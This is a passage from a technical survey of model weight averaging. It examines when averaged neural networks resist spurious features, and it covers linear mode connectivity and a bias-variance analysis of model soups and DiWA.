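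Dilution also helps only when a shared feature competes with the diluted ones. In *Learning Explanations That Are Hard to Vary*, Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues (2020) constructed data in which each environment has its own shortcut. With two environments, a vertical line separates the classes in one, a horizontal line separates them in the other, and a diagonal line separates them in the pooled data. Averaging a "vertical" and a "horizontal" linear classifier gives the same diagonal. Averaging halves the weight on each shortcut, but a linear classifier's prediction depends only on the sign of its score, so halving both weights doesn't change any predictions.

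Averaging may also dilute the environment-specific parts too little if they are large. In *Magging*, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2014) simulated 50 recordings of a common signal made of two frequencies. Each recording also contained noise and seven other frequencies, drawn from a set of a hundred, with random timing. Averaging should have shrunk these independent additions about sevenfold, yet the average still looked little like the common signal.

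Their alternative, magging, is a weighted average whose weights are non-negative and sum to one. It chooses the weights that make the combined predictions as small as possible. No such weights can remove an effect that every group shares, so the minimization reduces only the effects that differ between groups. In the simulation, magging recovered the common signal quite closely. In our example with four equal $u_e$, choosing the weights this way gives the plain average. But a plain average is vulnerable to a single model with a large peculiarity. If one $u_e$ had length 3 instead of 1, the plain average would leave a remainder of 0.87, compared with 0.57 for the best weights.

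### Variation between runs and between environments

The models in an ordinary model soup all train on the same data and differ only in seed, data order and settings, while models trained in different environments differ in the data itself. *Dataless Knowledge Fusion by Merging Weights of Language Models* (2022) makes a similar distinction between averaging to improve a model for a single dataset and averaging to combine models from several domains.

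Suppose that nearly every cow in a dataset stands on grass. Models trained with different seeds will all learn to use grass to recognize cows, so grass becomes part of $s$, and averaging a thousand of them keeps it at full strength. A feature learned in every run therefore need not be valid in every environment, which casts doubt on premise 4, that the shared component is what stays valid under shift. If we instead trained each model on pictures from a different country, and the usual background differed between countries, much of the background would fall into the $u_e$.

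*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) extends the argument from runs to environments by analogy. It averages reward models, which are trained on human or AI preferences to score another model's outputs. The paper argues that averaging keeps only the mechanisms that are invariant across runs, and compares this with research on mechanisms that are invariant across domains and so hold under shift. But all its reward models learn from the same preference dataset, and the paper notes that human labellers often fall back on simple criteria such as length or politeness. If longer answers usually win in the data, every run can learn to favour length, and averaging will not remove that preference. The analogy is more convincing for errors that vary between runs, such as memorized wrong labels.

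Developers can add variation between runs by varying the training settings, but models trained with extreme settings may average poorly, so Ramé and colleagues kept to mild ranges in their 2022 work on diverse weight averaging. The extra variety may also add little. Jang and colleagues found that mixing pairs of models fine-tuned with different settings raised ImageNet accuracy, but the gain disappeared when they replaced each model with an average of 20 models trained with its settings and different seeds. Differences between seeds seem to account for most of the benefit in that test, which did not cover shifted data.

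Teney and colleagues found a sharper contrast between the two kinds of variation. They worked on visual question answering, where a model might learn that questions beginning "What sport" usually have the answer "tennis". Their method trains a separate final classifier for each environment on top of shared features, penalizes differences between the classifiers' weights, and uses the mean of those weights for the final model. It improved accuracy under shift when they built the environments from prior knowledge, existing annotations or clustering. Random partitions didn't help, because random subsets all have the same biases and are in effect only extra runs. The penalty also shapes the features during training, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of averaging.

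### The link to invariance and gradient agreement

The idea of trusting what stays the same across environments comes from causal statistics. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) observe that the direct causes of a quantity should predict it in the same way even after something else in the system changes. Their method tests, for every subset of the available variables, whether a single linear rule with the same distribution of errors fits all the environments. It then keeps only the variables that appear in every subset that passes.

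This method is much more conservative than averaging. If the environments are identical, many subsets can pass, including the empty one, and the method then returns no variables, whereas averaging models from those environments keeps everything they learned, including anything spurious.

Arjovsky and colleagues adapted the idea to neural networks. Invariant risk minimization looks for a representation $\Phi$ of the input such that one classifier $w$ on top of it is the best choice in every training environment at once:

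$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_e R_e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{w'} R_e(w' \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e$$

where $R_e$ is the error in environment $e$. One of their examples shows how different this is from averaging. A cause $X_1$ has variance $\sigma^2$, the target $Y$ is $X_1$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and $X_2$ is $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. Because $X_2$ is an effect of $Y$, its link to $Y$ can break in a new environment. The best linear prediction of $Y$ within an environment puts weight $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ on $X_1$ and $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$ on $X_2$.

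| Model | Weight on $X_1$ (cause) | Weight on $X_2$ (spurious) |
|---|---|---|
| Environment with $\sigma^2 = 10$ | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Environment with $\sigma^2 = 20$ | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Average of the two | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| Invariant rule | 1 | 0 |

The two models hardly differ, so averaging them removes almost nothing, and most of what they share is the spurious variable. The example of the cows that stand on grass in 80% of one country's pictures and 90% of another's is similar. An invariance method would reject grass because the proportion varies, but grass is evidence for "cow" in both countries, so the average keeps it. Even training in separate environments doesn't guarantee premise 4.

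Parascandolo and colleagues test for agreement between environments during training. Ordinary training averages the gradients, the directions in which each example or environment would change the weights. They compare this to a logical OR, because a pattern found in only one environment still affects the weights. Their AND-mask sets a component of the gradient to zero unless enough environments agree on its sign. They prove that for purely random gradients from $d$ environments, the length of the plain average falls only as $1/\sqrt{d}$, while that of the masked average falls exponentially. If the mask requires unanimity, the masked average is about 0.30 times as long as a single environment's gradient with four environments and 0.04 times as long with ten, compared with 0.5 and 0.32 for the plain average.

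The AND-mask was the only method tested that reached perfect accuracy with new shortcuts on a harder version of the shortcut data, which also contained a complicated pattern common to all environments. Still, agreement on signs is a weaker condition than invariance. In the example with $X_1$ and $X_2$, both environments would raise the weight on $X_2$ from zero, so the mask would allow that change.

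*WARM* suggests that averaging the weights of a deep network works like an AND-mask, because a feature has to be present in successive layers to affect the output. The apparent conflict with the comparison to a logical OR arises because the AND-mask effect depends on weights in different layers multiplying each other, which premise 3 leaves out. If the network's response is linear, averaging only dilutes the environment-specific parts.

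### What each premise predicts

If the specific parts are unrelated, as premise 2 says, the distance between the averaged weights and $s$ should fall as $1/\sqrt{M}$. Jang and colleagues measured this distance for CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet with different seeds, using the average of 50 models to approximate $s$. The predicted distances below account for the averaged models being among those 50.

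| Models averaged | Distance from centre | Predicted distance | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Average accuracy under shift (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.13 | – | 79.72 | 46.37 |
| 2 | 9.19 | 9.19 | 80.24 | 47.76 |
| 3 | 7.44 | 7.43 | 80.35 | 48.18 |
| 5 | 5.63 | 5.63 | 80.47 | 48.53 |
| 50 | about 0 | 0 | 80.59 | 48.85 |

The fit is almost exact, so premise 2 looks sound for seeds. The accuracies also help explain why averaging seeds gave no measurable gain in *Altair-Nidhogg*. Two seeds gained only about 0.5 points on ImageNet, so the effect there may have been about as small, and the test too small to detect it.

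It is less clear that the $u_e$ contain features such as grass or fur. Jang and colleagues also added random noise to the centre, matching the noise in each layer to the spread of the real models. The resulting networks were about as accurate on ImageNet as real models. On ordinary data, the differences specific to one seed may therefore reduce accuracy no more than random noise of the same size. To show that averaging specifically removes spurious features, researchers need models whose spurious features they know in advance.

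For different environments, premise 2 is much less secure. Chaves, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domains through Subspace-Aware Model Merging*, measured how much of one model's update lies within the main directions of another's. The overlap was much higher among models fine-tuned on the six styles of DomainNet than among models fine-tuned on eight different tasks. They interpret this as a conflict, in which directions from one domain can dominate those from another. A large $s$ would also produce some overlap, since all six models learn the same classes. The measure doesn't separate $s$ from the $u_e$, so it can't show whether the $u_e$ are related, but it does rule out treating whole updates from different domains as unrelated.

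If premise 3 holds, accuracy won't collapse at weights between those of the models, and a weight average will behave almost like a prediction ensemble of the same models. If the average and the ensemble consistently differ, something other than linear dilution is affecting the results.

Premise 4 implies that the environment-specific parts are dispensable. Chaves and colleagues start from the opposite expectation, hoping that merging a model trained on animals in rocky terrain with one trained on animals in snow will help with animals on snowy mountains, because the merged model has something from each. *Separating Common and Unique Directions for Model Merging* (2026) splits updates into common and unique directions, then adds the unique ones back with a separate weight. This makes sense when the models were trained for different tasks, since what is unique to a model may then be a skill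 worth keeping.

In *Model soups need only one ingredient*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2026) split a single model's update into strong and weak directions. They argue that the weak directions add noise but may also carry signals useful for robustness. Reweighting the two groups retained much of the benefit of a soup without a second model. If one model can provide much of that benefit, agreement between models can't fully explain it.

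Premise 4 also predicts that keeping $s$ at full strength is good for robustness, and here the *Model Stock* results are awkward. The average of 50 seeds has almost no run-specific part left, yet it scored 48.85% under shift, barely above the 48.51% of the pretrained model. Model Stock itself, which mixes the pretrained weights back into the average of $M$ models, keeps a fraction

$$t = \frac{M\cos\varphi}{1 + (M-1)\cos\varphi}$$

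of the averaged update, where $\varphi$ is the angle between two updates. This gives the point closest to the centre on the line between the pretrained weights and the average. For our four models it is 0.8, and it reduces the distance from $s$ from 0.5 to 0.45.

Jang and colleagues attribute the gains to this closeness, but their results under shift don't support that explanation. The method scored 50.4% with two models, at a distance of 7.62 from the centre, and 50.2% with three, at a distance of 6.49. Both beat the centre by more than a percentage point. For all five shifted test sets, the best weights they found lay on the line between the pretrained model and the centre, and for ImageNet-A they lay much closer to the pretrained end than the best weights for ImageNet did. Shrinking $s$ therefore helped under shift even after the run-specific parts had cancelled. The most likely reason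 is that $s$ included changes that suit only ImageNet, which appeared in every run because all the runs trained on the same images.

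## When the weights of separate models can be averaged

Premise 3, that a network's output changes roughly linearly with its weights, fails for most pairs of networks trained from scratch. Two such networks can each be accurate while the average of their weights does no better than random guessing. Models fine-tuned from one pretrained model usually avoid this problem, but there are important exceptions, including models that rely on different features.

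### Why the average of two networks can fail

A network's hidden units, which compute the intermediate values between input and output, have no fixed order. If we swap two units together with all their incoming and outgoing weights, the network still computes the same function.

Suppose $x_1$ measures how cow-like an animal's outline is, and $x_2$ how camel-like it is. Two small networks each use two hidden units to compute a score for "cow". Each unit takes an input, replaces negative values with zero, and multiplies the result by an output weight.

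| Network | First unit reads | Output weight | Second unit reads | Output weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $x_1$ | 1 | $x_2$ | −1 |
| B | $x_2$ | −1 | $x_1$ | 1 |
| Average of A and B | $(x_1+x_2)/2$ | 0 | $(x_1+x_2)/2$ | 0 |

A and B compute the same function with their units in a different order, but averaging their weights gives a network that outputs zero for every picture. This also shows that the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, is not a convex function of the weights. If it were, the averaged network's loss could never be higher than the mean of the losses of A and B.

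A layer of 10 units has about 3.6 million possible orders, and a layer of 512 has more than $10^{1100}$, so two separate training runs are unlikely to arrive at the same one. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) describes a conjecture that this mismatch causes most of the difficulty in averaging separately trained networks, and that the networks lie in a single, roughly convex region of low loss once we reorder their units suitably.

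### Linear mode connectivity and a shared start

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, measure the problem by the error barrier between two sets of weights:

$$\max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1} \mathcal{E}\big((1-\alpha)\theta_1 + \alpha\theta_2\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathcal{E}(\theta_1) + \mathcal{E}(\theta_2)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the error rate. Two networks have linear mode connectivity if the barrier is about zero. In practice, Frankle and colleagues check 30 evenly spaced points and accept a barrier below two percentage points. Curved paths of low loss usually exist even between networks trained from different random weights, but they don't help with averaging, because the average lies on the straight line.

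In their main experiment, they trained two copies of a network from the same random starting weights, changing only the order of the data and the random distortions of the images. For four of the five standard networks they tested, the error of networks with weights between those of the two trained copies rose to the level of random guessing. The exception was a small network for handwritten digits. Since the hidden units began in the same order in both copies, a different initial order can't be the only obstacle to averaging.

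They then trained a single network partway, split it into two copies, and trained the copies separately. The copies ended up linearly connected if they had shared the first 3% of training for ResNet-20, a small image network, or the first 20% for the larger ResNet-50 on ImageNet. In the two mid-sized cases they checked, the result was the same when each copy trained for the full length after the split, so shorter separate training doesn't explain the connection.

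Networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model share a very long first stage of training. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) compared pairs of networks fine-tuned from one ImageNet model with pairs trained from scratch. They found no barrier between the fine-tuned networks, and some weighted averages of their weights performed slightly better than either network. The networks trained from scratch had clear barriers between them, even when they started from the same random weights. The table gives the distance between the weights of the two networks in each pair.

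| Task | Two fine-tuned networks | Two networks from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs (DomainNet) | 193 | 815 |
| Clip art (DomainNet) | 178 | 822 |
| Quick drawings (DomainNet) | 219 | 777 |
| Chest X-rays | 200 | 255 |

The distance between networks only partly explains whether their weights can be averaged. On chest X-rays, the networks trained from scratch were just 28% farther apart than the fine-tuned ones, yet there was a barrier between them.

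Neyshabur and colleagues also found that networks fine-tuned from the same starting weights tend to make the same mistakes, and averaging can't correct a mistake that all of them make.

### The weight average as an approximate ensemble

When models are close together, their weight average differs from their prediction ensemble only by a second-order term, as the first section noted. A Taylor expansion shows what that term is. Let $\bar\theta$ be the mean of the weights, $\delta_m = \theta_m - \bar\theta$ the deviation of model $m$, and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the output at $\bar\theta$. Then

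$$f(x,\theta_m) = f(x,\bar\theta) + \nabla f(x,\bar\theta)\cdot\delta_m + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta_m^\top H\,\delta_m + O(\|\delta_m\|^3)$$

The average of the left side over the $M$ models is the prediction ensemble, and the first term on the right is the weight average. The deviations sum to zero, so the second term vanishes when we average it. This leaves

$$f_{\text{ens}}(x) - f_{\text{avg}}(x) = \frac{1}{2M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\delta_m^\top H\,\delta_m + O(\Delta^3)$$

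where $\Delta$ is the largest distance of any model from the mean. If the curvature of the output is at most $L$ in every direction throughout the region, the difference is at most $L\Delta^2/2$. Halving all the distances therefore cuts this bound to a quarter.

For the toy network $f(x) = b \cdot a \cdot x$ from the first section, the second-order term is the entire difference between the ensemble's output and the weight-averaged model's output. It is only $0.01x$ when the two models have nearby weights ($a=b=1$ and $a=b=1.2$), but $x$ when they have opposite weights ($a=b=1$ and $a=b=-1$).

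Nobody knows $L$ for a real network, so we can't use the result to determine how close the models must be. Ramé and colleagues therefore require only that the models be linearly connected, and check the approximation by experiment. On Office-Home, weight averages of two to nine models were slightly more accurate than ensembles of the same models.

### Flatness and confidence

Wortsman and colleagues analysed the remaining gap for a soup of two models. Let $\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\theta_1 + \alpha\theta_2$ be the soup, $\delta = \theta_2 - \theta_1$ the difference between the models, and $f$ the raw scores for the labels. The ensemble averages the scores with the same proportions as the soup. With no assumption that the models are close,

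$$f_{\text{ens}} - f_{\text{soup}} = \int_0^1 w_\alpha(\tau)\;\delta^\top \nabla^2 f(\theta_\tau)\,\delta\;d\tau, \qquad w_\alpha(\tau) = \min\{(1-\alpha)\tau,\ \alpha(1-\tau)\}$$

The gap in scores is thus a weighted sum of the curvature along the whole line, with the most weight at the soup itself. To turn it into a gap in loss, they take three steps:

1. Approximate the difference in loss by the gradient of the loss times the difference in scores.
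2. Assume that the curvature of the scores is constant along the line. The integral then equals $\alpha(1-\alpha)/2$ times that curvature.
3. Use the chain rule to replace the curvature of the scores with the curvature of the loss, which introduces a variance term.

The result is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soup}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{ens}} \approx \frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{2}\left(-\frac{d^2\mathcal{L}_{\text{soup}}}{d\alpha^2} + \beta^2\,\mathbb{E}_x \text{Var}_{Y}\big[f_Y(x,\theta_2) - f_Y(x,\theta_1)\big]\right)$$

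Here $\beta$ rescales the scores so that the soup's confidence matches its accuracy, and $Y$ is a label drawn from the rescaled soup's predicted probabilities. A positive value means the ensemble is better.

The first term is zero if the loss is flat along the line, favours the soup if the loss curves upward like a bowl, and favours the ensemble if the soup is on a loss barrier.

The variance term always favours the ensemble, but it is small if the two models give similar scores or the soup is confident. Suppose the only labels are "cow" and "camel", $\beta = 1$, and the "cow" score minus the "camel" score is 2 higher in one model than in the other. If the soup gives "cow" a probability of 0.5, the variance is $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 2^2 = 1$. If it gives "cow" a probability of 0.99, the variance is about 0.04.

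Wortsman and colleagues tested the formula on 21 pairs of CLIP models, using ImageNet and its five variants. When they excluded the highest learning rate, $10^{-4}$, its predictions correlated strongly with the true gap and usually had the right sign. The formula predicted the gap in error rate much less well when they fixed $\beta$ at 1.

The variance term should grow under shift, since Abe and colleagues found that networks are less certain about shifted images. A larger variance term would favour ensembles, but soups of CLIP models were often more accurate than ensembles under shift. Either the loss curves upward more strongly under shift, or the approximation leaves something out.

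### Wide angles and high learning rates

Wortsman and colleagues found that pairs of models at a wider angle gain more from averaging, but this finding comes only from models trained with learning rates below $10^{-4}$. The angle also affects how well the Taylor result holds. If two updates have length $r$ and the angle between them is $\varphi$, each model lies at distance $r\sin(\varphi/2)$ from their mean. Widening the angle from 60 to 90 degrees doubles $\Delta^2$, which increases the potential gain from averaging but can also make the Taylor approximation less accurate.

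A high learning rate moves models farther from the pretrained weights. When Wortsman and colleagues raised the learning rate tenfold, to $3 \times 10^{-4}$, the error rose along the line between two CLIP models. They describe three regimes. At low learning rates, soups and ensembles perform similarly, and neither does especially well. At moderate rates, both do well. At high rates, the ensemble beats the soup, but both do worse than at moderate rates.

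Averaging failed more severely on text. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned five language models 32 times on each of four text classification tasks, with learning rates between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-3}$. The plain average of all 32 versions never beat the best single one. On a test of grammatical judgement, the average of the BERT-base models had a correlation score of 0.0, compared with 59.1 for the best single model. They suggest that the wide range of settings may be the cause. The greedy soup avoided these large drops.

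Starting from the same pretrained model doesn't always make averaging work, even for images. Besides the problem with extreme training settings, Ramé and colleagues found that averaged models could do worse than the individual models if the final classifiers, which are new for each task, started from different random weights.

### Models with the most to cancel may be the hardest to average

If averaging helps because the effects of spurious features cancel out, it should help most when the models rely on different spurious features. But two papers from 2022 suggest that these may be the models whose weights can't be averaged.

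Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, studied BERT models trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. The models started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random seed, which set the data order and the starting weights of the final classifier. A common shortcut on this task is to answer "yes" whenever the two sentences share the same words. This fails on pairs such as "The lawyer thanked the judge" and "The judge thanked the lawyer".

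Juneja and colleagues compared the five models that relied least on this shortcut with the five that relied on it most. On ordinary test data, there were loss barriers between the two groups but not within them. Each group therefore occupied its own basin, a region of low loss in which straight lines between models cross no barrier. They found similar clusters on a paraphrase task. Further training didn't bring the clusters together, because models near the middle of a cluster became more firmly part of it. They also tried to align the models by reordering units within each attention head, but found no reordering that helped.

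Juneja and colleagues found that interpolating between two models that rely on the same shortcut lowered the loss on sentence pairs where the shortcut fails, although accuracy didn't consistently improve. Averaging within a cluster can therefore reduce reliance on a shared shortcut, but the models that use the better strategy are across the loss barrier, in a different cluster.

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) trained two networks on different versions of CIFAR-10 so that they would use different mechanisms. One network saw images with a small box added at a position that revealed the label, and it learned to rely on the box. The other saw images without boxes and relied on the object. Curved paths of low loss connected the two networks, but no straight path of low loss did, even after the units were reordered to match.

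They also took a network trained on data in which 60% of the images had boxes and fine-tuned it on 2,500 images without any. With a small learning rate, it reached 75.8% accuracy on images without boxes but only 17.5% on images with randomly placed boxes. Networks fine-tuned at low or medium learning rates tended to stay linearly connected to the original network and to keep its shortcut. A method that deliberately pushed the network across a barrier raised accuracy with random boxes to 73.4%. If the pretrained model already relies on a shortcut, the settings that let fine-tuned models be averaged may also keep the shortcut in all of them.

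### How far the objection reaches

Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if a barrier remains between two models after accounting for the network's symmetries, the models use different mechanisms. They do not claim the converse, that different mechanisms always produce a barrier. In a linear model, for instance, we can interpolate between any two solutions without a barrier, whatever features they use. They argue from an analysis of a simplified network that two mechanisms can be linearly connected if they have similar complexity.

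This means the cancelling argument could still hold. Grass, sand and fur colour may be about equally easy to detect, and every model in the previous section's four-model example also uses the animal's shape. These models have much more in common than a network that relies only on a box and one that never uses it. The objection is strongest when some models rely almost entirely on a simple shortcut and others on a complicated valid feature.

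Averaging can still work when the models are somewhat more diverse. On the art images of Office-Home, Ramé and colleagues averaged the weights of 20 models trained with the same standard objective and reached 67.3% accuracy, compared with 62.9% for a single model. When they mixed models trained with three different objectives, the averaged model reached 68.4%. They didn't test whether the different objectives had led the models to use different spurious features, so this is only indirect evidence against the objection.

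A barrier can also be detected on ordinary held-out data, so a greedy soup will tend to reject models on the far side of it. But the soup starts from the model with the best ordinary accuracy, so it may stay in a basin of models that rely on shortcuts and discard the ones that would have helped most under shift. Prediction ensembles avoid this problem because they never use the weights between the models. If the members rely on different mechanisms, an ensemble may be worth the extra computation needed to run it.

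### Large pretrained models

*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls a shared pretrained starting point the most important factor for connectivity in language models. It adds that fine-tuned models typically stay in the pretrained model's basin. The BERT results show that there are exceptions, so a developer should check for a barrier before averaging.

Without a shared start, reordering units isn't enough for transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, because they have many more symmetries than a simple network. For example, inside an attention head we can multiply the query weights by any invertible matrix $A$ and the key weights by the inverse transpose of $A$ without changing the attention scores. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, learn transformations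 of this kind for both models that lower the loss along the line between their weights. The table shows the loss barriers between separately pretrained models.

| Method | Large image model | Language model, 160 million parameters | Language model, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain interpolation | 6.47 | 6.28 | 4.60 |
| Matching weights by similarity | 6.48 | 6.04 | 4.75 |
| Learned transformations of both models | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

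Guessing uniformly among ImageNet's 1,000 classes gives a loss of 6.9, so a barrier of 6.47 means the averaged model fails almost completely. The learned transformations remove most of the barrier, which suggests that much of the apparent distance between separately trained models comes from symmetries. The barrier also stayed low for a 6.9-billion-parameter model from the same Pythia family but was much higher for OLMo-7B, a language model of similar size, so whether the method works doesn't depend on scale alone.

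These results don't yet show that averaging improves robustness. A barrier of 0.23 means that, at the worst point on the line, the merged model gives the correct next token a typical probability about 20% lower than the original models do, whereas a useful soup has to be better than its members. Li and Shen also measured the barriers on standard test data, without any deliberate shift.

*Neural Thickets* (2026) finds that random changes to a small model's pretrained weights almost never improve its performance on a given task. In large, well-pretrained models, a substantial share of nearby weight settings improve performance, and different settings help different tasks. The paper's method tries many random changes, keeps the best and combines the resulting models by majority vote. It is competitive with standard reinforcement learning methods.

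Different solutions can therefore lie very close to the same pretrained weights, as the Taylor result requires. But *Neural Thickets* combines predictions rather than weights. Averaging the weights would dilute the random changes, so the result would mostly return to the pretrained model and lose much of what made each member useful.

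## Averaging as variance reduction, compared with flat minima

When the weights of several models can be averaged, the averaged model behaves almost like an ensemble that averages the same models' predictions. Ramé and colleagues (2022) use this similarity in their work on diverse weight averaging (DiWA) to apply a classical result about ensembles to weight averages. In their account, the predictions of single models vary around a typical prediction, and those of an averaged model vary less. A rival explanation is that averaging helps because it finds weights in a wide, flat region of low loss.

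### Splitting the error into four parts

Suppose a developer trains a model by a procedure with some randomness, for instance in the data order and the training settings. For an input $x$ with right answer $y$, let $\bar f(x)$ be the mean prediction over all the models that the procedure could produce. A single model predicts $\bar f(x)$ plus a deviation $d$. If we measure error by the squared distance from $y$, the cross term vanishes because the deviations average to zero:

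$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y - f(x))^2\big] = \underbrace{(y-\bar f(x))^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[d^2]}_{\text{variance}}$$

Now replace the single prediction with the mean of $M$ predictions. The bias stays the same, because the mean is still $\bar f(x)$ on average. The deviation becomes the mean of $M$ deviations, and its square contains $M$ terms of the form $d_m^2$ and $M(M-1)$ products of two different deviations:

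$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m d_m\Big)^2\Big] = \frac{1}{M}\,\text{var} + \frac{M-1}{M}\,\text{cov}$$

Moving from the ensemble to the weight average adds the second-order term from the Taylor expansion in the previous section. The expected error of a weight average is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\text{bias}^2 + \frac{1}{M}\,\text{var} + \frac{M-1}{M}\,\text{cov}\Big] + O(\bar\Delta^2)$$

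The four parts are:

- the bias, which is how far the typical prediction is from the right answer
- the variance, which is how much a single model's prediction changes from run to run
- the covariance, which is how strongly two models deviate in the same direction on the same input
- the locality term, which is the cost of averaging weights instead of predictions and is small if the models are close together

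Suppose the variance is 1 and the covariance is 0.3. The two middle terms then add up as follows.

| Models averaged | Variance part | Covariance part | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.475 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.285 | 0.335 |
| 60 | 0.017 | 0.295 | 0.312 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The first few models bring most of the gain, and the sum stays above 0.3 however many models are averaged. The error is this sum plus the squared bias. If the squared bias is 0.2, averaging four models cuts the error by 44%, from 1.2 to 0.675. If it is 5, the error falls by only 9%, from 6 to 5.475.

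For models from the same procedure, the covariance can't exceed the variance, so apart from the locality term, a weight average is never worse in expectation than a single member. The derivation above shows that the covariance has to be added to the error. *The Mean is the Mirage* (2026), which merges medical imaging models from different hospitals, mistakenly subtracts it, as if agreement between models lowered the error.

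Averaging doesn't remove a mistake that all the models share, whether we count it as bias or as covariance. Which of the two it is depends on what we treat as random. Suppose all the models train on one collection of photographs with an unusual number of brown camels. The effect of the brown camels is part of $\bar f$, and so counts as bias, if we treat the collection as fixed, but it counts as covariance if we treat the collection as one random draw that all the models share.

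### How variance reduction relates to cancelling

The formula for the deviations has the same form as the one for the combined remainder in the cancelling argument, which describes the same averaging in terms of weights instead of predictions. The mean prediction $\bar f$ corresponds to the shared component $s$, and the deviations to the run-specific components $u_e$. Four components of length 1 with pairwise inner products of 0.3 leave a remainder with a squared length of 0.475, the same number as in the table.

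The variance account needs fewer assumptions because it leaves out premise 4, the claim that what the models share is what stays valid under shift. It does not identify which features survive, and the formula holds even if the deviations are pure noise and correspond to no recognizable feature. A measured drop in variance is therefore not evidence that spurious features cancelled.

### Which shifts should averaging help with?

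Ramé and colleagues connect the bias to correlation shift and the variance to diversity shift. For the bias, they assume that the labels contain no noise and that the mean prediction is nearly right throughout the training distribution. Let $f_S(x)$ and $f_T(x)$ be the right answers in training and in testing, and $p_T$ the test distribution. Then the average squared bias is approximately

$$\int_{\text{familiar } x} (f_T(x) - f_S(x))^2\, p_T(x)\,dx + \int_{\text{new } x} (f_T(x) - \bar f(x))^2\, p_T(x)\,dx$$

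The first integral measures correlation shift. If the right answer for some input was 1 in training and is 0 in testing, that input contributes a full unit of error, and averaging more models doesn't change this.

The second integral covers inputs that could not occur in training, where the training data does not determine the mean prediction. Diversity shift introduces such inputs, so it can raise the bias as well as the variance. The cow on sand is a diversity shift under the definition that Ramé and colleagues use. If all the models rely on grass, they all get the picture wrong, and the error belongs to this second integral. Averaging therefore helps under diversity shift only with errors on which the models differ. Ramé and colleagues suggest that suitable pretraining can shrink this part of the bias by mapping unfamiliar images to familiar features.

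The result for the variance needs stronger assumptions. In the kernel regime, a network is so wide that training hardly changes its features. A fixed similarity $K(x, x')$ then determines how much learning about one input affects the prediction for another. Ramé and colleagues treat such a network as a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model with a known formula for the variance. They also assume that every training example has the same self-similarity $\lambda$ and that different training examples hardly resemble each other. The formula then reduces to

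$$\text{var}(x) \approx K(x,x) - \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_{i} K(x, x_i)^2$$

where the sum runs over the training examples $x_i$. Suppose $K(x,x) = \lambda = 1$. A new photograph with a similarity of 0.3 to five training photographs, and 0 to the rest, has a variance of $1 - 5 \times 0.09 = 0.55$. A pencil sketch with a similarity of only 0.1 to the same five has a variance of 0.95. Averaged over a test set, the variance grows with a standard measure of the distance between the training and test inputs. Labels don't appear in the formula at all.

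The assumption of squared error is fairly harmless, since the Brier score is a squared error and the identity from Abe and colleagues shows a similar gain for it. The other assumptions fit fine-tuned networks less well. Fine-tuned weights stay fairly close to the pretrained ones, which makes the kernel regime more plausible, but fine-tuning can also distort the pretrained features, which cannot happen in the kernel regime. Different inputs can also be similar, as two photographs of cows surely are. Ramé and colleagues note that trained networks show blocks of similar examples, and they only sketch how the proof might extend to that case.

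The result also assumes both the kernel regime and fixed starting weights, which are in tension. In a strictly linear regime, plain gradient training to zero squared error from fixed weights reaches the same function regardless of data order, so different seeds would produce no variance. The result is best read as a qualitative claim that training constrains predictions less on inputs far from the training data.

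### When the colour cue reverses

Colored MNIST tests the prediction about correlation shift because the link between a digit's colour and its label reverses in the third environment. The table shows Ramé and colleagues' accuracies (%) in that environment.

| Method | Settings chosen on training environments | Settings chosen on hidden environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10.3 | 21.5 |
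| Prediction ensemble of 20 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Weight average of 20 | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| Invariant risk minimization | 10.2 | 58.5 |

Colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time in this environment, so a model relying only on colour would score 10%. All the methods in the first column behave like such a model. The models share one mistake, as the bias result predicts. The problem isn't that their weights were unsuitable for averaging, because the prediction ensemble fails too. Averaging the weights also lowered accuracy slightly in the other two environments, from 71.5% to 69.1% and from 73.3% to 72.6%.

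The results in the second column give an advantage to methods that can use the hidden data to pick a good run, because a plain average of all 20 models leaves no runs to choose between. Without that selection, invariant risk minimization failed as badly as averaging did.

### Lowering the covariance with separate runs

The shift largely determines the bias and the variance, so a developer who wants a better average has to lower the covariance. DiWA does this with separate training runs:

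1. Take a network pretrained on ImageNet and train only a new final classifier, which gives all the runs the same starting point.
2. Fine-tune the whole network from there 20 times, with different data orders and image distortions and mildly different learning rates, weight decay and dropout.
3. Average the weights of all 20 models, or add models greedily as in a greedy soup.

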